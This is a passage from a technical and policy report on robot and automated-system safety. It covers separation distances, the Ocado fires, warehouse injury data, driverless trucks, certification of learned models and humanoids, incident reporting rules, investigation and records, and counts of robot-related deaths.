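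*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives typical values for a small arm. The arm moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15. With 8 cm added for the hand and 4 cm for measurement errors, the required distance between arm and person is about 35 cm if the arm brakes evenly. This uses the paper's assumption that the person approaches at 0.8 m/s. At the usual walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the distance grows to 53 cm.

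A fixed stop zone has to allow for the robot's highest speed and longest reach, so it often stops the robot unnecessarily. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that recalculated the zone around each part of a robot arm every tenth of a second, making it larger at higher speeds. Production took 11% longer than it would have with no safety stops, a smaller delay than with a conventional system that adjusted speed to distance.

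In the 2025 standard, the annex with the distance formula is mandatory, but the annex with the contact limits is only informative, according to ISO's table of contents (2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the new edition also links distance monitoring more explicitly to the reliability rules for safety functions.

### How far ahead a mobile robot must see

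A mobile robot carries its scanner, usually close to the floor. Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 m/s every second, and its designer adds 0.15 metres for measurement errors.

| Speed | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Shortest safe scanner field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.08 m | 0.33 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.33 m | 0.68 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.75 m | 1.20 m |
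| 2.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 1.33 m | 1.88 m |

Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so it grows sixteenfold between the first row and the last. The robot switches to a shorter field as it slows, because a 1.2-metre field would stop it short of every shelf it had to approach.

These distances protect a person who is standing still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.92 metres in the 1.2 seconds that a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s needs to stop. Protecting that person would require a field of 3.12 metres, and a robot with a field that long would hardly move in a busy aisle.

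Wear, a heavier load or a wet floor can make the calculation wrong. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the robot reacts 0.06 seconds later, its braking deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s², and the uncertainty in its position measurements grows by 10 cm. The required distance between robot and person increases by almost a metre, to 2.86 metres, with weaker braking accounting for 0.70 metres of the increase. A person standing two metres away, which was far enough before the change, is now 0.86 metres too close.

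### Standards for driverless trucks and mobile robots

ISO 3691-4, first published in 2020 and revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, such as automated forklifts and vehicles that tow carts. It requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop before hitting someone who is standing still. The site must also mark any area where a truck passes too close to a wall for a person to step aside, and the truck must slow down there. The rules on detecting people are less strict in enclosed areas that only authorised staff may enter.

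The American standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including those that carry an arm. Its first part, from 2020, is for manufacturers, and its second, from 2023, is for companies that install complete systems. An arm complicates the scanner calculation because it may reach beyond the protective field set for the robot's base. A designer can keep the arm folded while the robot drives, or enlarge the field to cover the arm's full reach.

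Driverless trucks usually restart by themselves once their path is clear, because staff would otherwise spend much of the day resetting trucks that had stopped for passing workers. In a robot cell, by contrast, closing the gate never restarts the machine.

A laser-guided forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at an American water bottling company in 2015 when it restarted automatically. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) report in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that he heard an alarm from the forklift, which had detected an obstruction. Investigators believe he went to remove a piece of plastic stuck to its forks without first pressing the emergency stop. He was probably crouching under the raised forks, outside the sensor's view. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work and lowered its forks onto him.

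The manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstruction. The investigators recommended that employers write this into their procedures, train workers in it and check that they follow it. These measures help, but they rely on workers remembering the rule when the machine already looks stopped. Designing the truck to require a manual reset when something is caught on its forks would be more dependable. The truck could still restart automatically after a person has crossed its path.

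### Stopping a whole fleet

A scanner protects only the area around one vehicle. Fleet software manages traffic across the floor by dividing it into sections, and a vehicle must reserve a section before entering it. If a worker has to pick up a fallen box in a robot-only area, a supervisor closes the sections around it. The software then stops issuing reservations for those sections, reroutes approaching robots, and either moves out the robots already inside or holds them in place.

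This software is usually too complex to count as a safety function, and its instructions travel over a wireless network that can fail. A worker who enters on foot therefore needs more protection than a supervisor closing the section on a screen. The access gate can have an interlock that stops the robots in that zone through a separate safety circuit. Designers also make each robot stop if it misses a regular signal, in case the connection is lost. If the robot waits half a second for the signal while travelling at 4 m/s, it moves two metres before it begins to brake.

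Stopping every robot on the floor is simple to order but can leave robots blocking fire doors and escape routes. The site can give them a few seconds to clear these places first, but this delays the stop for anyone already in danger. Before restarting the robots, staff need to confirm where each one is, because if someone has pushed a robot aside, the software may have the wrong position for it and send another robot into it.

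### The Ocado fires at Andover and Erith

Stopping the robots does little once one of them is on fire. At the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England, robots drove across the top of two storage grids and lifted out crates of groceries. Each grid was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. People were not meant to enter the grids, so a fire inside was hard to reach.

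At 1:41 a.m. on 5 February 2019, an electrical arc during charging set a robot alight. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019) reconstructs the next hour, partly from Ocado's video. The smoke detection system did not give the early warning it was designed to give. An engineer saw the fire at 2:15, and staff tried to put it out themselves instead of calling the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff then turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Staff turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service about an hour after the fire had begun.

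The building burned for four days and was a total loss. Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019).

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's follow-up report, *PRESENTATION* (2019), says it was difficult to see how the loss could have been prevented. The report mainly assesses what firefighters could have done after they arrived, so this need not contradict the earlier criticism of Ocado's staff. It still lists the late call and the sprinkler shutdown among the causes of the fire's growth. The fire service was also reviewing its own performance, so its conclusion that it could not have saved the building deserves some caution.

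Accounts differ on whether the robots stopped. IFSEC Insider, a fire and security trade publication, cites a report in The Times in which an unnamed firefighter said that robots were still moving across the grid and hampering the crews. Ocado maintained that a safety system had stopped the robots as soon as the fire alarm went off, and it made a legal complaint about the article. The fire service said it was unaware of the firefighter's claim. Even if Ocado's account is right, the robots may have kept running for some time after the fire started, because the automatic detection had failed.

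Ocado investigated the fire with its insurers and the fire service and found that a fault in an early type of charging unit had ignited a robot's plastic lid, according to Euronews (2019). Ocado removed the lids from its robots because they served no practical purpose. It also installed more smoke detectors and planned to add heat sensors.

On 16 July 2021 three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, in south-east London, and started another fire. About 800 staff had left before firefighters arrived, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The brigade received the call at 12:42 p.m. and sent around 100 firefighters, who had the fire under control by 2:17 the next morning. The sprinklers worked and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). The site was operating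 again two days after the fire began.

Ocado credits the measures it took after Andover for limiting the damage at Erith. This is plausible, but the effect of those measures is hard to separate from other differences between the two fires. The Erith fire started in the middle of the day, with hundreds of people in the building, while the one at Andover burned unseen for half an hour at night. Even so, firefighters needed more than 13 hours to control the Erith fire, which damaged a very small part of the grid. Automatic sprinklers are especially valuable in a building where people cannot easily reach the fire, provided nobody turns them off.

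### Injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses

Fires and crushing accidents are rare compared with the strains of ordinary warehouse work. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020 and found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Their working paper dates from April 2023, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

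Injuries counted as severe if the worker missed work, as with many broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains and repetitive strain that led to lighter duties but no time off. They rose most during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that workers at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but that some had to pick items two to three times as fast. Robots took over the walking and heavy lifting, so people repeated the remaining movements more often.

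The two percentages are not enough to determine whether injuries rose overall, because that also depends on how common each type was to begin with. If a conventional warehouse had four severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers, the changes would raise the total from 8 to about 9.5. If it had six severe and two non-severe, the total would fall to about 7.1.

Under this definition, an employer can get a severe injury counted as non-severe by offering the injured worker a desk job. If robotic sites have more light work to offer, this could explain part of the 40% fall. Amazon also chose where to install robots, so robotic and conventional sites may have differed in other ways.

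Other figures conflict with the study. Amazon records obtained by the news organisation Reveal showed that serious injuries occurred more often at robotic sites between 2016 and 2019, according to *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, a Wired article on the website of the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition. But Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries in 2022. The evidence that robots increase the pace of work, and with it repetitive strain, seems stronger than the evidence that they prevent serious injuries.

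### What a driverless freight truck does when it cannot continue

A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a freight truck that stops in a motorway lane may cause a worse accident than the original fault would have. The truck's safe state, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition, therefore depends on the road and on what has failed. A truck with a dirty sensor may be able to drive slowly to the next exit. If the fault is more serious, it pulls onto the hard shoulder, and it stops in its lane only if it cannot steer safely.

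To reach the shoulder after something breaks, the truck has to keep driving, so developers install backup braking, steering, computing and power. At 29 m/s (about 65 mph), a truck that slows gently, by 2 m/s every second, needs 14.5 seconds and about 210 metres to stop. Its backup systems have to work for at least that long, and longer if the shoulder is narrow or occupied.

Remote staff generally advise the truck without steering it. If it meets unusual roadworks, it can send them camera images so that they can decide whether it may follow a temporary lane. The truck still checks for obstacles and can override an instruction that would cause a collision. Remote staff cannot handle emergency braking, because the truck travels 29 metres for every second that the video is late or the person hesitates. If the connection fails, the truck has to stop safely without them.

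American rules give the driver of a stopped commercial truck ten minutes to put out warning devices such as reflective triangles, which a driverless truck with nobody aboard cannot do. Developers have asked regulators to accept flashing lights on the cab instead. Remote staff can call the police and send a repair crew, but the truck may wait a long time for help on an isolated road.

### Keeping the stop outside a learned model

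A learned model can choose a robot's route or grip while a separate safety controller handles the stop, as in a fenced cell. The alternative would be to prove that the model itself is reliable enough, which at performance level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 125 days for a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night. The test conditions would have to resemble those in every workplace where the model will operate, and retraining the model could mean repeating the tests.

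Keeping the stop separate is harder when a learned model detects the person. A laser scanner reacts to anything in its field, including a cardboard box. A camera with a learned model could stop the robot only for people, which would save a lot of time. But if the model misclassifies a crouching worker as a box, the safety controller never receives the signal to stop. For now, a sensible compromise is to let the model slow the robot earlier than the scanner would, but never let it override the scanner.

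ISO and IEC, the international body for electrical standards, addressed these questions in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469. It sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety, from a model that makes decisions inside a safety function to one that cannot affect safety. It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can check the first with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods, but no known methods are sufficient for the third. A large learned model that decides alone whether to stop a robot would be very hard to place in either of the first two.

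The report suggests measures such as having a simpler system monitor the model and take over when its output looks wrong, but none of its guidance is binding. ISO and IEC have since been working on a more detailed specification, TS 22440, to help developers show that a system containing AI is safe enough.

### Why humanoids are harder to certify

A separate safety controller can stop an ordinary robot arm by cutting its power, because the brakes then hold the arm in place. A two-legged humanoid may fall if its power is cut, and the software that keeps it balanced is often a learned model. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap".

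A humanoid could crouch or sit down before its power goes off, but the software that lowers it becomes part of the safety function and has to meet the same reliability requirements. If that software fails, the robot may fall anyway. A falling humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit someone about that far from its feet, or further if its arms are outstretched or it is carrying something.

Stopping distance is also uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety* explains that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance software and on where it is in its stride, so a designer has to use the longest time measured in tests. The robot may also be walking towards the light curtain while a person approaches from the other side. If the person moves at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 0.5 m/s, and the robot takes a second to stop, the distance between them can shrink by up to 2.1 metres in that second. The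 researchers designed a safety system from components capable of the highest reliability level, but they do not claim that level for the complete robot, because nobody has certified the part of the chain that makes it stop.

The new ISO 10218 covers only some of these hazards. In a comment on The Robot Report's article, Akshay Chalana noted that its definition of an industrial robot can now include a humanoid's arms, but that it does not cover the hazards of the humanoid moving around the floor. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Its committee has to decide what counts as a safe stop for a machine that may fall, and how to test that stop when the result depends on the robot's posture, its load and the floor.

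Until a standard is finished, the simplest way to use a humanoid is to keep people out of its reach, with a fence or light curtain placed far enough away to allow for a fall. Separating the robot from people loses much of the advantage of building it to work in spaces designed for them. A wheeled base wide enough to stay upright without power avoids such falls, but it cannot climb stairs.

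## Reporting, investigation and restart after an error

Stopping a machine or a trading program limits the harm, but the people responsible still have to preserve the evidence, tell the authorities and decide when to start again. Preserving evidence can conflict with rescue and restart. Raising a robot arm to free a trapped worker changes the position an investigator would want to measure, and rebooting a controller may erase its record of the last few seconds.

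### Securing the evidence

In an American factory, the employer controls the scene. Supervisors free the injured person, lock out the machine and keep others away. A careful employer also photographs the switches, keys and padlocks and copies the controller's fault log before anyone repairs anything. The federal rule on reporting injuries sets deadlines for telling OSHA but does not require the employer to leave the scene undisturbed. In Ontario, nobody may disturb the scene of a death or critical injury until an inspector gives permission, except for urgent reasons such as saving a life. Preserving the scene matters most when someone may have bypassed an interlock with a spare key, because anyone can remove the key in a second.

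After a driverless truck crashes on the road, the police secure the scene and can measure skid marks themselves. But much of the evidence is in the truck's computers and on the operator's servers, and police usually need the company's help to read the logs.

After a trading error, there is no physical scene to close off. The exchange has a record of every order it received, but only the trading firm can show why its program sent them. The firm's technicians want to repair the program quickly, but each repair changes the evidence. A repair can also make the error worse, as when Knight removed new code from the servers that were working correctly. Copying the affected server before changing it preserves the evidence and lets the technicians restore the server if the repair fails.

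### Who has to be told, and how soon

American employers must report serious injuries to OSHA under the rule set out in eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*. Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required the manufacturers and operators named in its order to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect in June 2025. Exchanges report system failures to the SEC under Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014. EU financial firms have reported major IT incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act adds a reporting duty for companies that supply high-risk AI systems.

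| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the report become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA injury report | A work accident kills a worker, puts one in hospital as an in-patient, or causes an amputation or the loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | OSHA, or the state's own agency | Partly. OSHA publishes data on severe injuries, with employers' names |
| NHTSA crash report | A crash on a public road with the automated system on at some point in the 30 seconds before it | 5 days for serious crashes, the 15th of the next month for others | NHTSA | Yes, in monthly data with some details removed |
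| Regulation SCI | A disruption, intrusion or compliance failure in the systems of an exchange or similar body | Immediately, then in writing within 24 hours; quarterly for most minor events | SEC | No, but the exchange must generally inform affected members |
| DORA | A major IT incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, normally within 24 hours of noticing it; later reports follow | National financial supervisor | No. EU authorities publish anonymous totals |
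| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system causes serious harm | 15 days, cut to 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Usually the market surveillance authority where it happened | Article 73 does not require it |

The deadlines also start at different moments. NHTSA's five days begin when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not checked the claim. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is still fresh, and that waiting for verification would delay them. DORA's four hours begin only once the firm has decided that the incident is major.

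Firms can lose time deciding how serious an event is. Regulation SCI allows an exchange to skip immediate notice to the SEC only if it can tell at once that the event is minor. In 2024 the SEC fined Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, $10 million over a 2021 intrusion into its systems. The company had taken four days to conclude that the effect was minor.

A prompt report can still be misleading. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Anyone designing a safe state most needed to know about the dragging, because the car did further harm while trying to reach a safe state.

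### What the duties leave out

OSHA's rule applies only to harm to workers, so an employer does not have to report a robot that wrecks a $2 million machine but hurts no one. According to OSHA's *A summary of the Fatality and Severe Injury and Illness Reporting Requirements*, employers must report a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the accident, and a hospital admission only if it occurs within 24 hours. If a robot arm crushes a worker's hand at 10 a.m. on Monday and the hospital admits the worker at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, 28 hours later, the employer does not have to report it. Employers also do not have to report an injury that an emergency department treats without admitting the worker, unless it is an amputation or the loss of an eye.

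NHTSA's order covers only publicly accessible roads, so it excludes a collision inside a closed freight yard. If a driverless truck scrapes a post on a public road and causes $300 of damage, the operator must report it the following month because the truck struck an object. If a car scrapes the stationary truck and causes the same damage but no injuries, no report is due, because the threshold is $1,000 for minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one.

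A near miss without contact is not a crash under the order. If the truck brakes for no reason and the car behind stops in time, the company does not have to report it to NHTSA. If the driver behind swerves into a barrier instead, the truck counts as involved in the crash when someone alleges that its braking contributed. Commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to widen the reporting requirements, but it declined to require reports of near misses or successful automatic interventions because of the extra work for industry. It also declined to collect total mileage. NHTSA uses the reports as an early warning of defects, and without mileage they cannot be used to calculate how many crashes a company's vehicles have per mile.

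Regulation SCI covers exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading systems, but not ordinary trading firms. A firm that repeated Knight's error would therefore not have to report it under this rule, however many shares it affected. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

DORA applies to trading firms as well as exchanges. An incident usually counts as major only if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds, such as two hours of downtime or €100,000 in costs and losses. An error like Citigroup's would be hard to fit to these criteria because the bank's trading systems were running.

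A loss that only the firm bears may still become public because the firm has to tell its investors. Knight, a listed company, disclosed its loss to investors the next morning. The duty to disclose depends on how much the loss matters to shareholders, so a small broker might have to announce a $50 million error quickly, while a large bank might not have to mention it.

Errors that a control catches are the least visible. If Citigroup's hard blocks had rejected the whole $444 billion basket, none of these five duties would have required the bank to tell anyone outside, even though the confusing entry screen and the missing price would have been just as dangerous. Large firms block orders routinely, so regulators cannot want a report of every one, but they could reasonably ask for a yearly sample of the worst.

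### When Article 73 starts to matter

It appears that nobody will have to file an Article 73 report before December 2027. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date still shown on reference sites such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it binds only providers of high-risk AI systems. The amendments of July 2026 left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), those rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even after the rules start, a system already on the market is exempt until its design changes significantly.

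The duty will also cover less of factories, logistics and finance than its wording suggests. The July amendments removed machinery from the group of products to which Article 73 applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Road vehicles were already outside the group, and when lawmakers update vehicle rules, they have to take into account the AI Act's technical requirements but not its reporting duty. Trading algorithms are not on the list of sensitive uses.

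The list includes software that assigns work to people according to their behaviour or monitors their performance. A warehouse program that sets each picker's pace could qualify. The act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. If a worker suffered serious strain injuries because the software kept raising the pace, the supplier might have to report the injuries, although proving a likely link would be difficult.

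Unlike OSHA's rule, Article 73 covers serious damage to property and the environment. It does not cover near misses, because the system must have caused harm. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

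Providers may still be unsure what to report. The act gave the Commission until August 2025 to issue guidance, but the Commission did not publish a draft and reporting template for consultation until 26 September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The classification rules now start later, so the delay matters less.

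### Who may authorise a restart

An American employer generally decides for itself when to restart a machine after an accident. OSHA can order the employer to correct a hazard, but if the employer contests the order in good faith, the time allowed for the correction does not start running until the case ends. OSHA has to ask a federal court to stop work that poses an imminent danger. A British inspector can issue a prohibition notice on the spot, and the employer may not resume the activity until it has dealt with the danger. The British system makes it harder for an employer to restart because of production pressure, but it depends on an inspector reaching the site.

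Before restarting a robot cell, staff should remove any bypass, test every gate and stop, and run the program at reduced speed with nobody inside. Personal lockout padlocks help because a manager who wants the line running cannot just assume that everyone has finished.

For driverless vehicles, the operator decides when to restart unless a regulator has suspended its permission to drive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the San Francisco accident and would reinstate them only if the company met the department's requirements. Suspending the whole fleet made sense because every car ran the same software, so a flaw in the learned model would be present in all of them, whereas a mechanical fault may affect only one vehicle.

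Preset rules determine when market-wide and price-band trading pauses end, but the exchange decides when to reopen after a technical failure. Regulation SCI requires the exchange to have plans for resuming trading by the next business day after a wide-scale disruption and for restoring its most critical systems within two hours. These targets protect investors who need to trade, but they also put pressure on the exchange to reopen before it understands the fault.

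A trading firm usually restarts its own program without asking a regulator. In the EU, it must retest an algorithm after a material change, even if the change is a hurried repair. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also requires firms to check and reconcile their data when they recover from an IT incident. Without an accurate record of which orders went through, a restarted program could send them all again.

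Firms can reduce the risk by restarting with a much lower limit. The faulty program described earlier buys $10,000 of shares a thousand times a second. If the firm restarts it with a position cap of $50,000 and the fault is still there, the program stops after five orders, and a 1% fall in the price then costs $500. Someone other than the trader who loses money while the program is off should approve the return to normal limits.

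### Three ways to investigate

A firm's own review is usually the fastest, because its staff know the systems and can start at once. Ocado's review of the Andover fire led it to change the design of its robots. DORA requires financial firms to review the causes of a major incident that disrupts their core business. But the firm chooses how widely to look, and managers may prefer to blame a failed component rather than staffing or their own decisions. Lawyers may also advise against publishing anything that an injured worker could use in court.

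A regulator can demand documents and compel answers, so it can expose failings that a firm would rather hide. This is why the public accounts of Knight and Citigroup are detailed. But enforcement is a slow way to learn from errors. Knight's case took over a year and Citigroup's about two. A settlement may also include findings that the firm has neither admitted nor contested in court. And because a regulator building a case looks for breaches of existing rules, an accident that happened even though everyone followed the rules may lead to no case and no published account.

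Aviation separates the search for causes from punishment. Under the international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates independently of the aviation regulator. It cannot fine anyone or order changes, but it publishes its findings and recommendations. Manufacturers and airlines may send engineers to help, but not lawyers or insurers. Federal law bars the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages but allows much of the factual material.

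Aviation also has a system for learning from near misses. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. A similar system for factories might encourage technicians to report routine interlock bypasses that managers would not put in writing.

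### The case for an independent board

The NTSB has already applied this method to an automated vehicle. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. A firm or prosecutor could have ended the inquiry with the safety driver, who was watching a video on her phone, but the board also criticised Uber's safety management and the state's weak oversight. A regulator would find it awkward to publish such criticism of itself.

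Financial markets arguably need such a board more, because some errors can't be attributed to a single firm. After the 2010 flash crash, the regulators' staff produced a valuable account in less than five months, but they were examining a market whose rules their own agencies had approved. An independent board could also have obtained the order records that outside researchers lacked and tested the competing explanations, including the role of the delayed price reports.

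Learned models strengthen the argument. If several warehouses use the same supplier's model to detect people, a private review at one may lead to a correction that the others never hear about. A board could warn all of them, as aviation investigators do when they find a fault in a part used in many aircraft.

There are serious objections to having an independent board investigate these errors. Workplace injuries are far too common for a board to study each one in depth, as it can with airliner crashes. A board for all three sectors would need experts in robot brakes, motorway driving and order books, which have little in common. Publishing exactly how a trading control failed could help someone exploit the same weakness elsewhere. It is also harder to promise an investigation that doesn't assign blame when the error may be a crime, as with Sarao's spoofing. Independent investigations can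 also be slow, and the NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash.

Many factory accidents also have familiar causes. Engineers would probably learn little from another long inquiry into a missing padlock, and the money might be better spent on inspectors. The United States already has a workplace programme that investigates selected deaths without issuing fines, and it examined the driverless forklift in 2015. Giving this programme the power to compel evidence would be simpler than creating a new agency.

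Independent teams within each sector, with a legal right to evidence and the freedom to choose their cases, therefore look more useful than a single board for all sectors. They should concentrate on errors that involve several firms, a widely used model or a failure of the rules. The NTSB can already do this for vehicles on public roads, but financial markets have no permanent equivalent.

### Records from learned models and agents

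Investigators can often explain a fixed program's error by reading its code, but for a learned model they need to run the same model again on the same input. This requires an exact copy of the model, the data it received, the settings, and any software that prepared the data or acted on the result. The safety controller's separate records show whether a stop signal arrived and when the motors lost power.

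If a mobile robot hits a crouching worker, the investigator can run the saved camera image through the saved model. If the model labels the worker as a box, the error is probably in the model or its training data. If it correctly detects a person, the fault may be in the link to the controller or in the brakes. Without the image, or with a newer version of the model, the investigator cannot use this test to tell these explanations apart.

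At Tempe, the car's records let investigators reconstruct what the software had done. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but reclassified her several times, including as a vehicle and as a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the history of her movement, so it could not reliably predict that she would cross the car's path. Investigators could not have learned this from a log that recorded only the final braking command.

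One uncompressed high-definition camera recording 30 images a second produces about 11 gigabytes a minute, or 16 terabytes a day, so keeping everything is expensive. A robot can instead keep the latest minute in memory and save it permanently whenever a protective stop occurs. This works for sudden accidents but may lose the evidence of an error that nobody notices for an hour. Compression saves space, but it can change the image enough to alter what the model detects.

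To trace an error by an AI agent, investigators need a record of its instructions, the documents and messages it read, every request it sent to a software tool, every reply, and any approval by a person. If an agent orders 10,000 pallets instead of 100, the mistake could have come from the model, a misleading supplier page or a tool that misread the number. The firm also has to record which version of the model it used. If it rents the model over the internet, the provider may have replaced that version by the time anyone investigates. Even the same version can give different answers to the same request, so a repeat test may not reproduce the error, which leaves the original log as the best evidence.

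Current rules require some of these records:

- EU high-frequency trading firms must keep time-ordered records of every order, change and cancellation for five years. American brokers report their orders to a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered after the flash crash. Both show what a program did, but not necessarily which inputs led a model to do it.
- The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires certain machines with self-changing behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. Records of updates to safety software must last five years.
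- The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but these duties start on the same postponed dates as the classification rules.
- OSHA requires employers to keep injury records for five years. It has no general rule requiring them to keep a robot's movement logs.

Six months is a short retention period for records of an error that builds up slowly or an injury that leads to a lawsuit. A firm that has had an accident should immediately suspend automatic deletion of records and have its suppliers do the same.

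Getting information can be as difficult as retaining it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, gives national authorities full access to the supplier's documentation and training data where they need it. They can obtain source code only if it is necessary to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. If an authority cannot finish an investigation because another company built the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office for help, and the office has up to 30 days to pass on the relevant information.

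The AI Office can also order companies to retain data, but mainly where the same company or group built both the general-purpose model and the system based on it. This power does not cover AI in machinery or systems that financial institutions provide as part of financial services. Investigators of an error by a trading agent or a factory robot will therefore have to rely on national authorities and whatever data the firm has kept.

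## What the incident records show, 1992 to 2026

Researchers have used public accident reports, compensation claims and news coverage to count deaths and injuries involving robots, mostly in the United States. They usually had to find the cases by searching short written descriptions for words such as "robot", so their totals depend heavily on who wrote the descriptions and how. Trading errors are even harder to count because most of the records are private.

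### Deaths at work

The most detailed American count comes from NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace safety. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 robot-related deaths in the national census of fatal work injuries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states compile this census from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. Layne searched its descriptions of deaths for terms including "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each result to check that a robot had been involved. Layne excluded deaths whose descriptions mentioned robots only as part of the worker's usual job.

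Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths and mobile ones in seven. In 32 cases the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The descriptions gave the type of maintenance for 17 of them, 12 of whom were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The early deaths in Michigan and Japan fit the same pattern.

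Manufacturers employed 32 of the 41 workers. Ohio and Michigan, where much of the car industry is based, had six deaths each.

The total is uncertain. In 2017 NIOSH reported that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's study covers two more years but has 20 fewer deaths. A stricter check of each case probably explains much of the gap, so the total depends heavily on what counts as robot-related. Layne still suspects an undercount, because some descriptions had little detail and the search left out terms such as "manipulator" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot).

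On either count, robots cause a tiny share of deaths at work. Layne's figure averages 1.6 a year, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2023* (2024) recorded 5,283 work deaths from all causes. The total fell to 5,070 in 2024, according to the National Demolition Association's *For Your Information* (2026). Even if Layne had missed two deaths for every one counted, robots would account for fewer than one work death in a thousand.

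For later years, anyone can search OSHA's accident investigations by keyword, but a match for "robot" does not always mean that a robot caused the accident. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024, nine of them fatal. Only three of the fatal accidents' titles mention a robot, one of which was a spot welder. According to another title, the employee died of natural causes. The other five titles, including one for a death while lubricating machine rollers, do not show what a robot had to do with the accident.

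### Severe injuries

American employers must report amputations, eye losses and hospital admissions to OSHA. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015–2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and broken bones in the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

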